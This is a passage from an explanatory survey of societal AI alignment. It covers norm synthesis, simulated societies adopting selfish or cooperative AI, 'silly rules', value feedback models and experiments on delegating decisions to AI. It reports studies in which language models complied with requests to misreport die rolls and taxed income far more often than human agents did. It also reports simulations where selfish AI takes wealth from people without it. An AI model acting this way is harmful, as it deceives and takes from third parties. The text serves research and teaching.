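Even with perfect value functions, finding the right norm can take too long. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) studied how to find a norm from records of behaviour in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*. Each record is a sequence of states with a label for whether things went well. A traffic authority, for example, might have records of journeys that ended in collisions and journeys that didn't. Drivers don't directly control whether they collide, so the authority can't just forbid collisions, but it can forbid something that drivers do control.

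Each norm has a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline. For example, once a car enters a school zone, it must not exceed 30 kilometres an hour until it leaves. The task is to find a norm that every bad record violates and no good record does. No such norm exists if a bad record differs from a good one only by staying in its first state for an extra step, because norms of this form can't distinguish the two.

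Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable norm exists is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed norm against the records, but no known method finds a suitable norm quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof translates a well-known logic puzzle into records of behaviour. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each variable becomes a choice about which state counts as a deadline, and each clause becomes a good record that the norm must allow. A fast way to find norms would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, along with every other problem in the class NP.

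The result also covers obligations, sets of norms, and the problem of finding the smallest change that would make an existing norm work. An authority may prefer such a change because people have already accepted the old rule. Choosing the best set of compatible norms, as Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues do in their border example, is at least as hard.

These results concern the worst case. Delivery companies face equally hard routing problems every day, and their software finds good answers to most of them. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues use similar software. Simpler objectives can also make the problem easier. The two-person tax required only a derivative, and Dell'Anna and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for goals of a simple logical form, a computer can find a suitable social law in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

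Measuring a norm's alignment is also difficult because the number of paths grows so fast. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are more than a million billion paths. Sierra and colleagues suggest averaging over a random sample of paths. A sample estimates ordinary effects well but can easily miss rare catastrophes. If one path in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, a random sample of 1,000 paths has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Testers would have to look for those paths deliberately.

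## Simulated societies with different AI norms

Even if an authority could compute the best norm for AI systems, the norm would only take effect if people used systems that follow it. They might prefer an AI that puts its owner first, and their neighbours might copy them. Researchers can explore this by simulating a population that chooses among AI systems with different norms and seeing which systems spread. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but those consequences are hard to work out by hand when hundreds of people react to one another.

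Fernandes and colleagues, who named the societal value alignment problem, built a simulated society whose members meet in pairs and play a game for wealth. Some members decide for themselves, while others have adopted an AI that decides for them. Members occasionally compare their wealth with someone else's and tend to copy those who are richer.

### A game that people misread

A follow-up paper sets out the game in detail. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020), in *Adoption Dynamics and Societal Impact of AI Systems in Complex Networks*, give each player four possible actions, so every game has 16 possible outcomes. For each outcome, the computer draws a stake R at random between −3 and 3, and two numbers, z₁ and z₂, between 0 and 2. The players then receive

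u₁ = R + 0.2 × z₁ × |R|

u₂ = −R + 0.2 × z₂ × |R|

Whatever one player wins through R, the other loses. The second term is a small bonus for each player. The average stake is 1.5 and the average bonus is 0.3, so a typical outcome transfers much more wealth than it creates.

People without AI see every payoff with a random error of up to 5 points in either direction. The average error is about 1.7 points, which is larger than the average stake, so they are close to guessing. They look for a *Nash equilibrium* of the game as they see it, a pair of actions where neither player would gain by switching alone. An AI sees the true payoffs for both players and can predict what a human opponent will do, but it can't predict another AI.

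The paper includes a smaller game with two actions each. The table gives the true payoffs, with the human's first.

| | AI plays left | AI plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Human plays top | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Human plays bottom | 1, −5 | −1, −1 |

In the paper's example of a misreading, the human correctly expects the AI to prefer right. But she thinks she will then lose 1 point by playing top and 2 by playing bottom, when she would actually lose 3 by playing top and 1 by playing bottom. So she plays top. The outcome then depends on the AI's norm.

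| AI norm | Rule against a human | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Play the equilibrium of the true game | Right |
| Selfish | Maximise the owner's payoff | Right |
| Utilitarian | Maximise the sum of both payoffs | Left |
| Human-conscious | Benefit the owner without making humans worse off on average | Depends on its record |

The *human-conscious* AI compares the total its human opponents have earned against it with the total they would have earned against a simulated human. If the first total is at least as high, the AI looks for an action that gives its owner a positive payoff, so here it plays right and the human loses 3. If the first total is lower, it looks for an action that gives its opponent a positive payoff. Neither action does so here, so it follows the utilitarian rule instead and plays left.

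Copying is also partly random. In the network version, a member who compares herself with someone 10 points richer has a 73% chance of copying that person's choice, and a 50% chance if they are equally rich. A member without AI can copy an adopter only if her own wealth reaches a threshold set by the price of AI.

### What people adopt

In the original model, each member plays once against every other member, and her wealth is the total of her payoffs. When nobody has AI, average wealth is 149. When all four types of AI are available, 54% of the population adopts selfish AI and averages 370, while the people without AI average −104.

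These figures show that selfish AI creates almost no wealth. The population's average is 0.54 × 370 + 0.46 × (−104), or about 152, only 2% above the average without AI. Compared with the all-human society, adopters gain 221 points each and everyone else loses 253. So nearly all of the adopters' gain is a transfer from people who don't have AI, and their losses then leave them too poor to buy it.

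If everybody had utilitarian AI, the average would be 378, more than the selfish adopters get and about two and a half times the all-human figure. But nobody keeps utilitarian AI when the other types are available, for the reason shown in the small game above. Two utilitarian AIs would choose top and left and get 0 each, while two selfish AIs would choose bottom and right and lose 1 each. But a utilitarian AI that plays top against a selfish one loses 3, while the selfish one gains 1. Any one member therefore does worse by using the norm that is best for the whole society, and people who copy the rich will abandon it.

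Human-conscious AI does better. If it is the only type allowed, adoption settles near 40%, and the two groups average 168 and 172. Both averages are above 149, so the system meets Fernandes and colleagues' two conditions, that adopters benefit and nobody else loses. (The paper prints one of the improvements as a ratio of 1.23, but 168 divided by 149 is 1.13.) The population's average is about 170, well short of the 378 that utilitarian AI could produce. The result also depends on banning selfish AI, which displaces human-conscious AI once it is on sale. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that society would need outside regulation to reach this outcome.

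The human-conscious rule also counts its totals across all human opponents together. The woman who lost 3 points in the small game gets nothing back. If her loss leaves the AI's total short, the AI makes up the difference to whichever human it meets next. The rule therefore protects non-adopters only as a group, and an AI could satisfy it while repeatedly taking from some of them and giving to others.

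Fernandes and colleagues also consider a majority and a minority, and give the gap between the two groups' gains as

(4b − 2)nc.

This formula holds if each person has n encounters, gains c from each one with a member of her own group, and loses c from each one with a member of the other group. If the majority makes up a share b of the population, a majority member gains bnc and loses (1 − b)nc, for a total of (2b − 1)nc. A minority member loses the same amount overall, and the formula is the difference between the two totals. With 100 encounters worth 1 point each and a majority of 60%, each majority member gains 20 points and each minority member loses 20. With a majority of 90%, they gain and lose 80. Minority members lose because they meet fewer people from their own group, even though every encounter follows the same rule and nobody intends to harm them.

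### How far to trust the numbers

Selfish AI wins in this model even though every AI knows everyone's payoffs, so better engineering couldn't change that result. But the same assumption makes the positive result less convincing, because a real human-conscious AI would have to estimate how well its opponents would have done without it, and its developer would have a motive to underestimate it.

The finding that selfish AI mostly transfers wealth depends a lot on the payoffs. In the network version, at least, the stakes are five times as large as the bonuses on average, so there is much more to take from others than to create. That isn't true of an AI that finds new drugs. Fernandes and colleagues wanted a world in which people can gain together, and they chose the size of the bonus. A larger one would presumably leave non-adopters with smaller losses. They did vary how badly people misread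 the payoffs in the network version, and report that this didn't change the general pattern.

The inequality figures are also hard to interpret. The Gini coefficient normally runs from 0 to 1, but it can fall outside that range when some people have negative wealth. For two people with 8 and −6, the formula from the earlier tax example divides a gap of 14 by twice the total, which gives 3.5. When nearly half the people in a simulated society have an average wealth of −104, its Gini coefficient can still show that it is more or less unequal than another simulated society, but we can't compare it with a real country's.

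Fernandes and colleagues show that competition among buyers doesn't guarantee AI that is good for everyone, but the 54% isn't a forecast of how many people will buy selfish AI. Anyone who thinks the market will solve the problem has to point to something the model leaves out. An obvious candidate is repeat dealings, since people in the model meet only once and can't refuse to deal again with someone who cheated them.

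### Choosing whom to deal with

The follow-up paper, by Fernandes and colleagues, adds that possibility. It places 1,000 members on a network in which most have a few links and a handful, the hubs, have many. Half the members start with AI, split equally among the four types. Members play only against those they are linked to, and in some versions they can cut a link and form a new one with a random member. Under *conservative* rewiring, they cut links that leave them worse off than a link between two humans would. Under *greedy* rewiring, they also cut links that leave them equally well off.

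The table shows average wealth at the end of the simulations. The figures are smaller than before because each member has only about four links.

| World | Without AI | Selfish AI | Utilitarian AI | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 1.39 | – | – | 1.39 |
| Fixed links, AI has a price | −0.31 | 5.01 | – | 1.24 |
| Fixed links, AI is free | – | 1.38 | – | 1.38 |
| Conservative rewiring | −0.10 | 0.25 | 10.24 | 2.71 |
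| Greedy rewiring | 0 | 0 | 11.70 | 3.11 |
| Everyone has utilitarian AI | – | – | 3.05 | 3.05 |

With fixed links and a price, selfish AI is again the only type to survive. About 30% of members adopt it, compared with 54% in the first model. (The text gives 31% and a caption 29%, but only 29% fits the average of 1.24.) The population as a whole is now poorer than it was without AI.

Making AI free removes the gap between rich and poor but doesn't make anyone better off. Everyone adopts it, about 77% choose the selfish type, and the average goes back to 1.38 because each member and her opponents now all have perfect advisers. In this model, a government that subsidised AI for the poor would end the exploitation but return people to where they started.

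Letting members change partners has little effect on which types survive until they get about 99 chances to do so for every chance to copy someone. At that point, utilitarian and human-conscious AI suddenly become common, and each of the four AI types ends up with roughly a quarter of the population. People without AI almost disappear.

Adopters of utilitarian AI prosper by cutting links with everyone else. Under conservative rewiring they average 14 links, while every other group averages less than one. Under greedy rewiring no other group has any links. A utilitarian AI tries to maximise the total payoff in each game, but its owner gains only from dealing with other owners of utilitarian AI, and the rewiring rule lets her drop everyone else. People without AI would like to deal with these owners but get dropped. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that their rewiring rules are strictly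 selfish.

The last two rows of the table are a good test of the welfare functions from the first section. A utilitarian function would rate the greedy world slightly above the one where everyone has utilitarian AI, 3.11 to 3.05, even though about three quarters of the population in the greedy world have nothing. The utilitarians in the greedy world are richer only because they have nearly four times as many links. They make about 0.8 points per link in both worlds.

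Two modelling choices help to produce this result. Members can have any number of partners without penalty, and they can copy only those they have links to, so outcasts cannot imitate the group that is doing well. Fernandes and colleagues suggest letting members copy others they have no links to, and adding new links over time so that outcasts can return. They found no outcome that was good for both adopters and non-adopters, but say that one may exist under other conditions.

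### Rules that seem pointless

In these societies, the only way to respond to a selfish AI is to avoid it. Real communities also punish people who break their norms, which works only if enough members are willing to punish. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) studied how members can tell whether enough of them are willing.

Ethnographers found that men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, spent four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they killed most of their game with a shotgun. They smoked the feathers, used only dark ones, and kept the arrows warm. An AI that learned arrow-making by working out what helps an arrow fly would drop most of these practices. But one man made his arrows differently, with bright feathers and much longer shafts. The others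 mocked him, and he was the only man who didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule *important* if following it directly benefits someone else, as a speed limit does, and *silly* if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. The term doesn't imply that the people who live by these rules find them silly. They claim that silly rules carry information, because people who will rebuke a neighbour for breaking a dress code will probably also rebuke a thief.

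In their model, 100 members meet in pairs under a randomly chosen rule. One member is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is the type who punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses points, but everyone still sees whether the bystander was a punisher. Silly rules add encounters without reducing the number of important ones, so if 90% of encounters involve silly rules, members get nine extra observations for each important one.

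Members don't know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from experience. Suppose a member's experience is equivalent to seeing 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. She estimates the share at 60%, and seeing one more non-punisher lowers her estimate only to 30/51, or 59%. If a crisis shakes her confidence, her experience might count as only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Her estimate is still 60%, but seeing one more non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40%, and she may leave a good group. Members who leave don't come back, because people outside the group learn nothing new about it.

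Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated groups for each setting. When members were confident and 60% of them were punishers, silly rules did no good and could do harm, because punishers lose a fraction of a point each time they show that they will punish. When they lost 0.02 points per encounter, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. An important encounter is worth 0.1 points on average, since each member is the victim half the time and gains 0.2 on average when she is. If nine silly encounters come with it, a punisher who shows this in all ten loses 0.2 points, which is more than the important encounter is worth.

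The result reversed when signals were less burdensome and members' confidence was shaken. About 75% of the groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often and lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so that leaving was the right decision, the groups with many silly rules broke up fastest. Silly rules helped members find out sooner whether there were enough punishers to make staying worthwhile.

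This can be a problem for the methods in the last section. A designer who scores each norm by how well it promotes equality or safety would give a dress code about zero and might remove it to avoid having to enforce it. Unless the designer also simulated the dress code's effect on people's confidence in the other norms, they would miss that effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a similar question about self-driving cars. If many machines join a community and ignore its silly rules, people may have fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforces the important ones.

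They also think an AI should learn to tell important rules from silly ones. Silly rules can vary arbitrarily between places, but there should be a reason when important ones do. When an AI can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. For example, a robot assisting an ambulance driver should put pedestrians' safety before etiquette.

The model shouldn't be read as a defence of tradition, though, because it leaves out the burden on outsiders who must obey the rules but aren't members of the group. One of the paper's examples of a silly rule is a requirement to cover one's head in public. A woman who has to follow it might accept that it helps her neighbours gauge the state of their society and still ask why they can't gauge it some other way.

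In this model, members already know all the rules and how to enforce them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that start out knowing neither. The programs forage for several kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so a program that falls ill has trouble learning which berry caused it. If other programs punish it for eating the poisonous kind, the penalty is immediate, so it can more easily learn to avoid those berries.

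Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The group did better overall, even though the programs gave up good food and spent effort on punishment, because the extra taboo helped them learn to enforce and obey rules in general. The benefit here comes from practice, whereas in the earlier model it came from information. Both models show that a rule that is useless in itself can still be useful to a group that has it, but neither shows that human dress codes or food taboos arose for these reasons.

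### Language models that form conventions

The agents in these simulations follow short formulas or learn from scratch, whereas language models have already learned a great deal about human norms in training. This makes it difficult to tell whether a model learned a community's rule from the community or from its training data. *Reading the Room* (2026) avoids this problem by using 48 invented silly norms. Some use made-up words, and others are arbitrary demands, such as writing more than 400 words. The model receives no instruction to follow the norms and has to infer them from how a community behaves in a debate. Since these norms are unlikely to appear in its training data, a model that follows them has probably learned them from the debate.

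Groups of language models can also create conventions that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), models met in pairs and each chose a name from a list, with a reward for choosing the same one. The population settled on a shared name, even though each model remembered only its own recent encounters and could not see the whole group.

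Some names won much more often than expected by chance, even when individual models showed no preference among them at the start. A developer who tests one copy of a model for bias, finds none and releases a million copies could therefore still see the population drift towards one option. Ashery and colleagues also found that a large enough committed minority, whose members always used a different name, could overturn an established convention.

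Names are an easy case because nobody minds which name the agents settle on. If the flat-hunting agents from the first section developed a convention about how long to wait before raising a bid, it could favour families who can wait longer. A convention can be stable and universal among AI agents and still be bad for the people they represent, who took no part in forming it.

### When AI changes the values it learns from

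Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that it is a mistake to treat people's values as fixed. All the work described so far does this, even when people's choices change. They review research in psychology and economics which suggests that people form many of their preferences through what they do and the tools they use. For example, music recommendations can turn a casual listener into an avid fan over a weekend. If an AI made those recommendations, what it then learns about her tastes is partly a measure of its own effect on her.

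Kanwal and Tran therefore want to treat alignment as a problem of control over time. Designers would ask how a system changes what people want and limit changes that depend on manipulation or that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. As with Baum's manipulated values, somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, turned the feedback into equations. Each person in their model has a personal AI assistant. Call the person's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values that would serve her best in current conditions E. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, each time step works like this:

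new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its picture at speed λ and pulls the person back towards that picture with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α alignment strength, reasoning that people will trust and rely on an assistant that fits them well. Experience also pulls the person towards E with strength w.

Suppose that conditions change steadily, so that E moves by v at each step. In the long run, V and M move at the same speed. For M to keep up, V must be ahead of it by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ at each step, and experience has to make up for this as well as moving her forward by v. It follows that her values trail behind conditions by

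(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

The table uses v = 0.01 and w = 0.1.

| Assistant | α | λ | Person trails by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | any | 0.10 |
| Strong influence, learns fast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Strong influence, learns slowly | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

An assistant that learns slowly multiplies the person's delay by five, and she can't tell this from how well it fits her. In the model, she uses the assistant more the closer M is to V. That distance is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. With the slow learner it is 0.2 whether the assistant influences her strongly or not at all, so she trusts it equally in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, in which the person and her assistant agree with each other while both fall behind the world.

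They also warn of *value lock-in*, in which people become stuck with outdated values. In the simplified equations above, the lock-in is permanent only if the assistant never updates. Suppose that M stays at 0 forever while conditions jump to 1. With the same α and w, the person's values settle at one third. If the assistant updates at all and conditions then stay constant, her values eventually reach 1. For most products, then, the equations predict a long delay rather than permanent lock-in, though the delay may still be harmful if conditions keep changing.

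Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that adapt, and the formula supports this because a larger λ always shortens the delay. But the equations leave out any benefit of adapting slowly, even though an assistant that remembers its user's earlier beliefs can sometimes be more useful. An assistant with λ = 1 takes on whatever its user thought a moment ago, which is close to the flattery that Kazeev and Phan complain about.

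The more serious difficulty is with E, because the model assumes that every situation has a best set of values and that people gain by moving towards it. If a country slides into dictatorship, the values that serve a person best may be obedience and silence, and an assistant that slowed her adjustment would be helping her. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a society can be a moral necessity and say that they are making no ethical claim. Their model can be used to study how quickly values follow conditions, but not to decide whether they should.

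Feedback can also make an error grow. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models distorted information that passes between a society and an AI that retrains on what the society produces. It reduces the long-run behaviour to the average distortion in society and in the AI, and finds that a single condition determines whether both die out. As an invented example, suppose that in each round society keeps 80% of its own distortion and adds 30% of the AI's, while the AI keeps 50% of its own and adds 40% of society's. Without the other's influence, the distortion in each would fade. Together, their distortion grows by about 3% a round in the long run. If a filter halves what the AI absorbs from society, the distortion shrinks by about 6% a round instead. The paper derives the minimum filtering that a regulator would need, but it concerns false information. A filter for values would be much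 harder to justify, because someone would have to label other people's values as distortions.

None of these feedback models lets a community revise its norms when its values change. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme on this problem. They describe two tipping points. At one, people's values differ so much from a norm that they stop following it and force a revision, as when most passengers ignore a strict mask rule. At the other, a norm has been in force long enough to change what people care about. They add that norms can change too fast as well as too slowly, because people can't coordinate if norms keep changing. They call for simulations to estimate where the tipping points lie, and for ways to measure how far a community's norms and values have diverged. Without such measurements, a regulator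 who sees widespread rule-breaking can't easily tell whether to enforce the rule or replace it.

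## Experiments with people

In the simulated societies, people copied whoever was richer, and selfish AI spread. Real people might refuse a machine that harms others, or they might admire considerate machines and buy selfish ones anyway. Experiments can help us find out, although most use imaginary crashes or small sums of money.

### Cars that people praise but wouldn't buy

Suppose a self-driving car can't avoid a crash. It can stay on course and kill ten pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan put choices like this to Americans in six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger. Approval depended on how many pedestrians this would save, and in the second survey it fell to 23% when the number was one.

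People answered differently when they thought about buying the car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated out of 100 how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises casualties. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

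Utilitarian AI had the same problem in Fernandes and colleagues' simulations, where everyone gained if others used it but any one person did better without it. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that people, on average, opposed legal enforcement of such sacrifices, even to save ten lives. People also said they would be much less likely to buy a car under such a law, with a median likelihood of 21, compared with 59 without it.

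A law that puts buyers off self-driving cars could cause more deaths than it prevents. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that these cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents. Suppose they would reduce a country's road deaths from 1,000 a year to 100, and requiring them to minimise casualties would save another 5 lives a year. If the requirement delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and it would take 180 years to save as many.

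This argument depends on how well the surveys predict sales. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns that answers to such surveys may not reflect the real situation. Respondents received 25 cents to imagine a very rare crash in a car they couldn't yet buy, in scenarios where it was certain who would die. The question about the law also makes it hard to separate dislike of the algorithm from dislike of government control. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say that attitudes so early in a public debate may not last.

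The dilemma may also be weaker for people who drive alone. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the third survey as showing that people who imagined themselves without passengers slightly preferred the casualty-minimising car, and notes that most cars carry only one person. In a virtual driving study by Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, participants generally steered to spare the greater number, and one condition involved sacrificing themselves. But the crashes were virtual, so the study is better evidence of what people think is right than of what they would buy.

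### Paying into a common fund through an agent

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied decisions that affected what participants actually received. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

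If all six give 2 units every round, the fund reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. A player who gives nothing can keep all 40 if the other five make up the difference. If everyone gives nothing, each player keeps only 4 units on average.

In one version, players chose one of five programs to play for them and couldn't change it during the game. Three each gave a fixed amount every round. The fourth gave only when the others had given little in the previous round, and the fifth only when they had given enough. In another version, players configured their own program by setting a threshold and choosing how the program would respond to contributions above and below it.

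| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six programs that people chose | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six programs that people configured | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Delegation appears to help, but the number of groups is small. In the second and third rows combined, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six. The players were mostly university students in Brussels. Payoffs varied more when programs played, so some people paid much more than others for their group's success.

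Fernández Domingos and colleagues think programs help because they act as a *commitment device*, a way of tying oneself to a plan. A person who sees others holding back may feel betrayed and stop giving, but someone who has delegated to a program can't stop in response. Despite the higher success rates, most players said they would rather play for themselves next time. People also distrusted the programs. In mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought humans had contributed more than the programs, which had actually contributed slightly more.

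A larger follow-up by several of the same researchers was less encouraging. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of loss. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that delegated reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 that played for themselves.

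The result depended on how finely people could adjust their contributions. When they could give only 0, 2 or 4, groups that delegated paid more into the fund, but success rates didn't differ significantly. When they could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded, and significantly fewer of the groups that delegated did. The programs' total contributions were often close to the target on average but varied widely, so some groups overshot and others fell short. People who had delegated couldn't change their plans during the game, even to pay a little more when the fund was a few units short in the ninth round, as direct players could.

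Delegation did better than direct play after a failure. When Terrucha and colleagues gave the players an unannounced second game, people who had delegated and failed raised their contributions. Groups that had failed while playing directly tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded, though only seven groups had failed this way.

The two studies differ in group size and in the chance of loss, and the chance of loss changes what a sensible player should do. With a 50% risk, a player in a group where nobody gives anything can expect to end up with 20 units, the same amount she would keep by giving her fair share. With a 90% risk, cooperation is clearly better for the group. Together, the studies suggest that delegation can make people more willing to contribute, but they don't show that it makes a group more likely to succeed.

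### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which people can earn more by lying. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. The table gives approximate figures from the first two studies.

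| How people reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of lying. To cheat by writing rules, someone has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, they can ask for profit and leave the program to work out how. The dial figure makes people look especially bad because only one of the seven settings counts as honest, and a person who moved it one notch may not have thought of this as cheating. But the main result also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

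In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were no more likely to ask this of a machine than of a person. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, many human agents refused, even though complying would have earned them more, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

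The pattern was similar when participants reported income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The tax task matters more for societal alignment because cheating takes money from a third party. In this task, people also asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked other people to, telling machines to declare 83% of the income on average and people 85%.

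Köbis and colleagues tried adding ethical reminders to the models' instructions. In the die task, a general statement about fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4, but the three newer models usually still cheated. Explicitly forbidding misreporting at the end of the user's message worked best, but this requires the developer to anticipate each kind of misconduct. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may behave differently.

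### Why delegation helped in one game and harmed in another

The two games reward different behaviour, so it isn't surprising that people chose generous programs in the common-fund game and dishonest ones in the die game. In the high-risk version of the common-fund game, a selfish program endangers the player's own money because the group may miss the target. In the die game, cheating always earns the player more, at the experimenters' expense.

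Timing also matters, because delegation in the common-fund game forces people to decide before anyone has provoked them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which people acted more fairly when they programmed an agent, but also when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation. This suggests that the benefit comes from planning ahead, which doesn't require a machine. In the die game, no one can provoke the player, so she gains nothing from committing early.

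A third difference is how explicit people's choices had to be. A player who picks the program that always gives nothing knows what she is asking for, whereas a player who sets the profit dial can avoid thinking about it. This can't be the whole explanation, since honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when people had to write every rule themselves. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving players in the common-fund game a dial that runs from "reach the target" to "keep my money".

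Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. A family that tells its agent to "get us the flat as cheaply as possible" has done something like turning the dial to profit. If the agent first asks whether it may invent a rival offer, the family has to decide openly whether to lie. Some families will still say yes, so the agent also needs to be able to refuse.

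### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

Other experiments let people choose the norm itself. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to divide a common fund the way a majority would vote for. In each of ten rounds, one player (the "head") receives 10 coins and three others (the "tails") receive between 2 and 10 each, with the same amount for every tail in a group. Each player decides how many coins to invest in the fund. The experimenters multiply the total investment by 1.6, and a rule divides the proceeds among the players.

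Suppose each tail receives 4 coins and invests them all, while the head receives 10 and invests 5. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three familiar rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Divides the fund | Head ends with | Each tail ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By coins invested | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of her own coins each player invested | 8.9 | 7.8 |

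Each rule has a weakness. Equal division returns only 0.4 coins to a player for each coin she invests, so people are tempted to invest nothing and share the returns on what others invest. The libertarian rule removes this temptation but preserves the original inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head would end up with 10 coins if she invested nothing and 8.8 if she invested everything, so she has little reason to invest, and the tails don't benefit from her coins.

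Koster and colleagues looked for a more popular rule in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. These *virtual players* predict how much a person will invest next, and they tend to vote for whichever rule pays them more relative to the coins they started with.
2. A second network proposed ways to divide the fund. Reinforcement learning adjusted it to win more votes from the virtual players in contests with the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other rules in a simulated tournament.
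3. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted. The chance of playing the final rounds under a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely.
4. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

The resulting rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to anyone who invests less than about half of their coins. It won 66% of votes against equal division, 61% against the libertarian rule and about 54% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people to divide the fund, paying them for each vote they won, and the AI's rule won 63% of the players' votes against them.

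The AI's rule had its narrowest overall win against the liberal egalitarian rule, and which of the two was more popular depended on how unequal the group was. The AI's rule won 64.5% of votes when everyone received 10 coins, but only 43.5% when the tail players received 2 coins each. A rule that an AI learned in one town might therefore lose the vote in a poorer one.

The votes are also weak evidence that a rule is fair. In the questionnaire after the game, the best predictor of a person's vote was which rule she thought would make her better off. The tails had three of the four votes, so a rule could win easily while treating the head badly. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call the "tyranny of the majority", and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective.

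The others' need for her money protected the head in this game. Koster and colleagues trained another version of the AI on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the tails, so real heads soon stopped investing and everyone was worse off. Overall, 57% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. The experiment didn't test a game with three rich players and one poor one, where the poor player would lack the head's power because she would have one vote and few coins to withhold.

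### Choosing a rule before knowing your place

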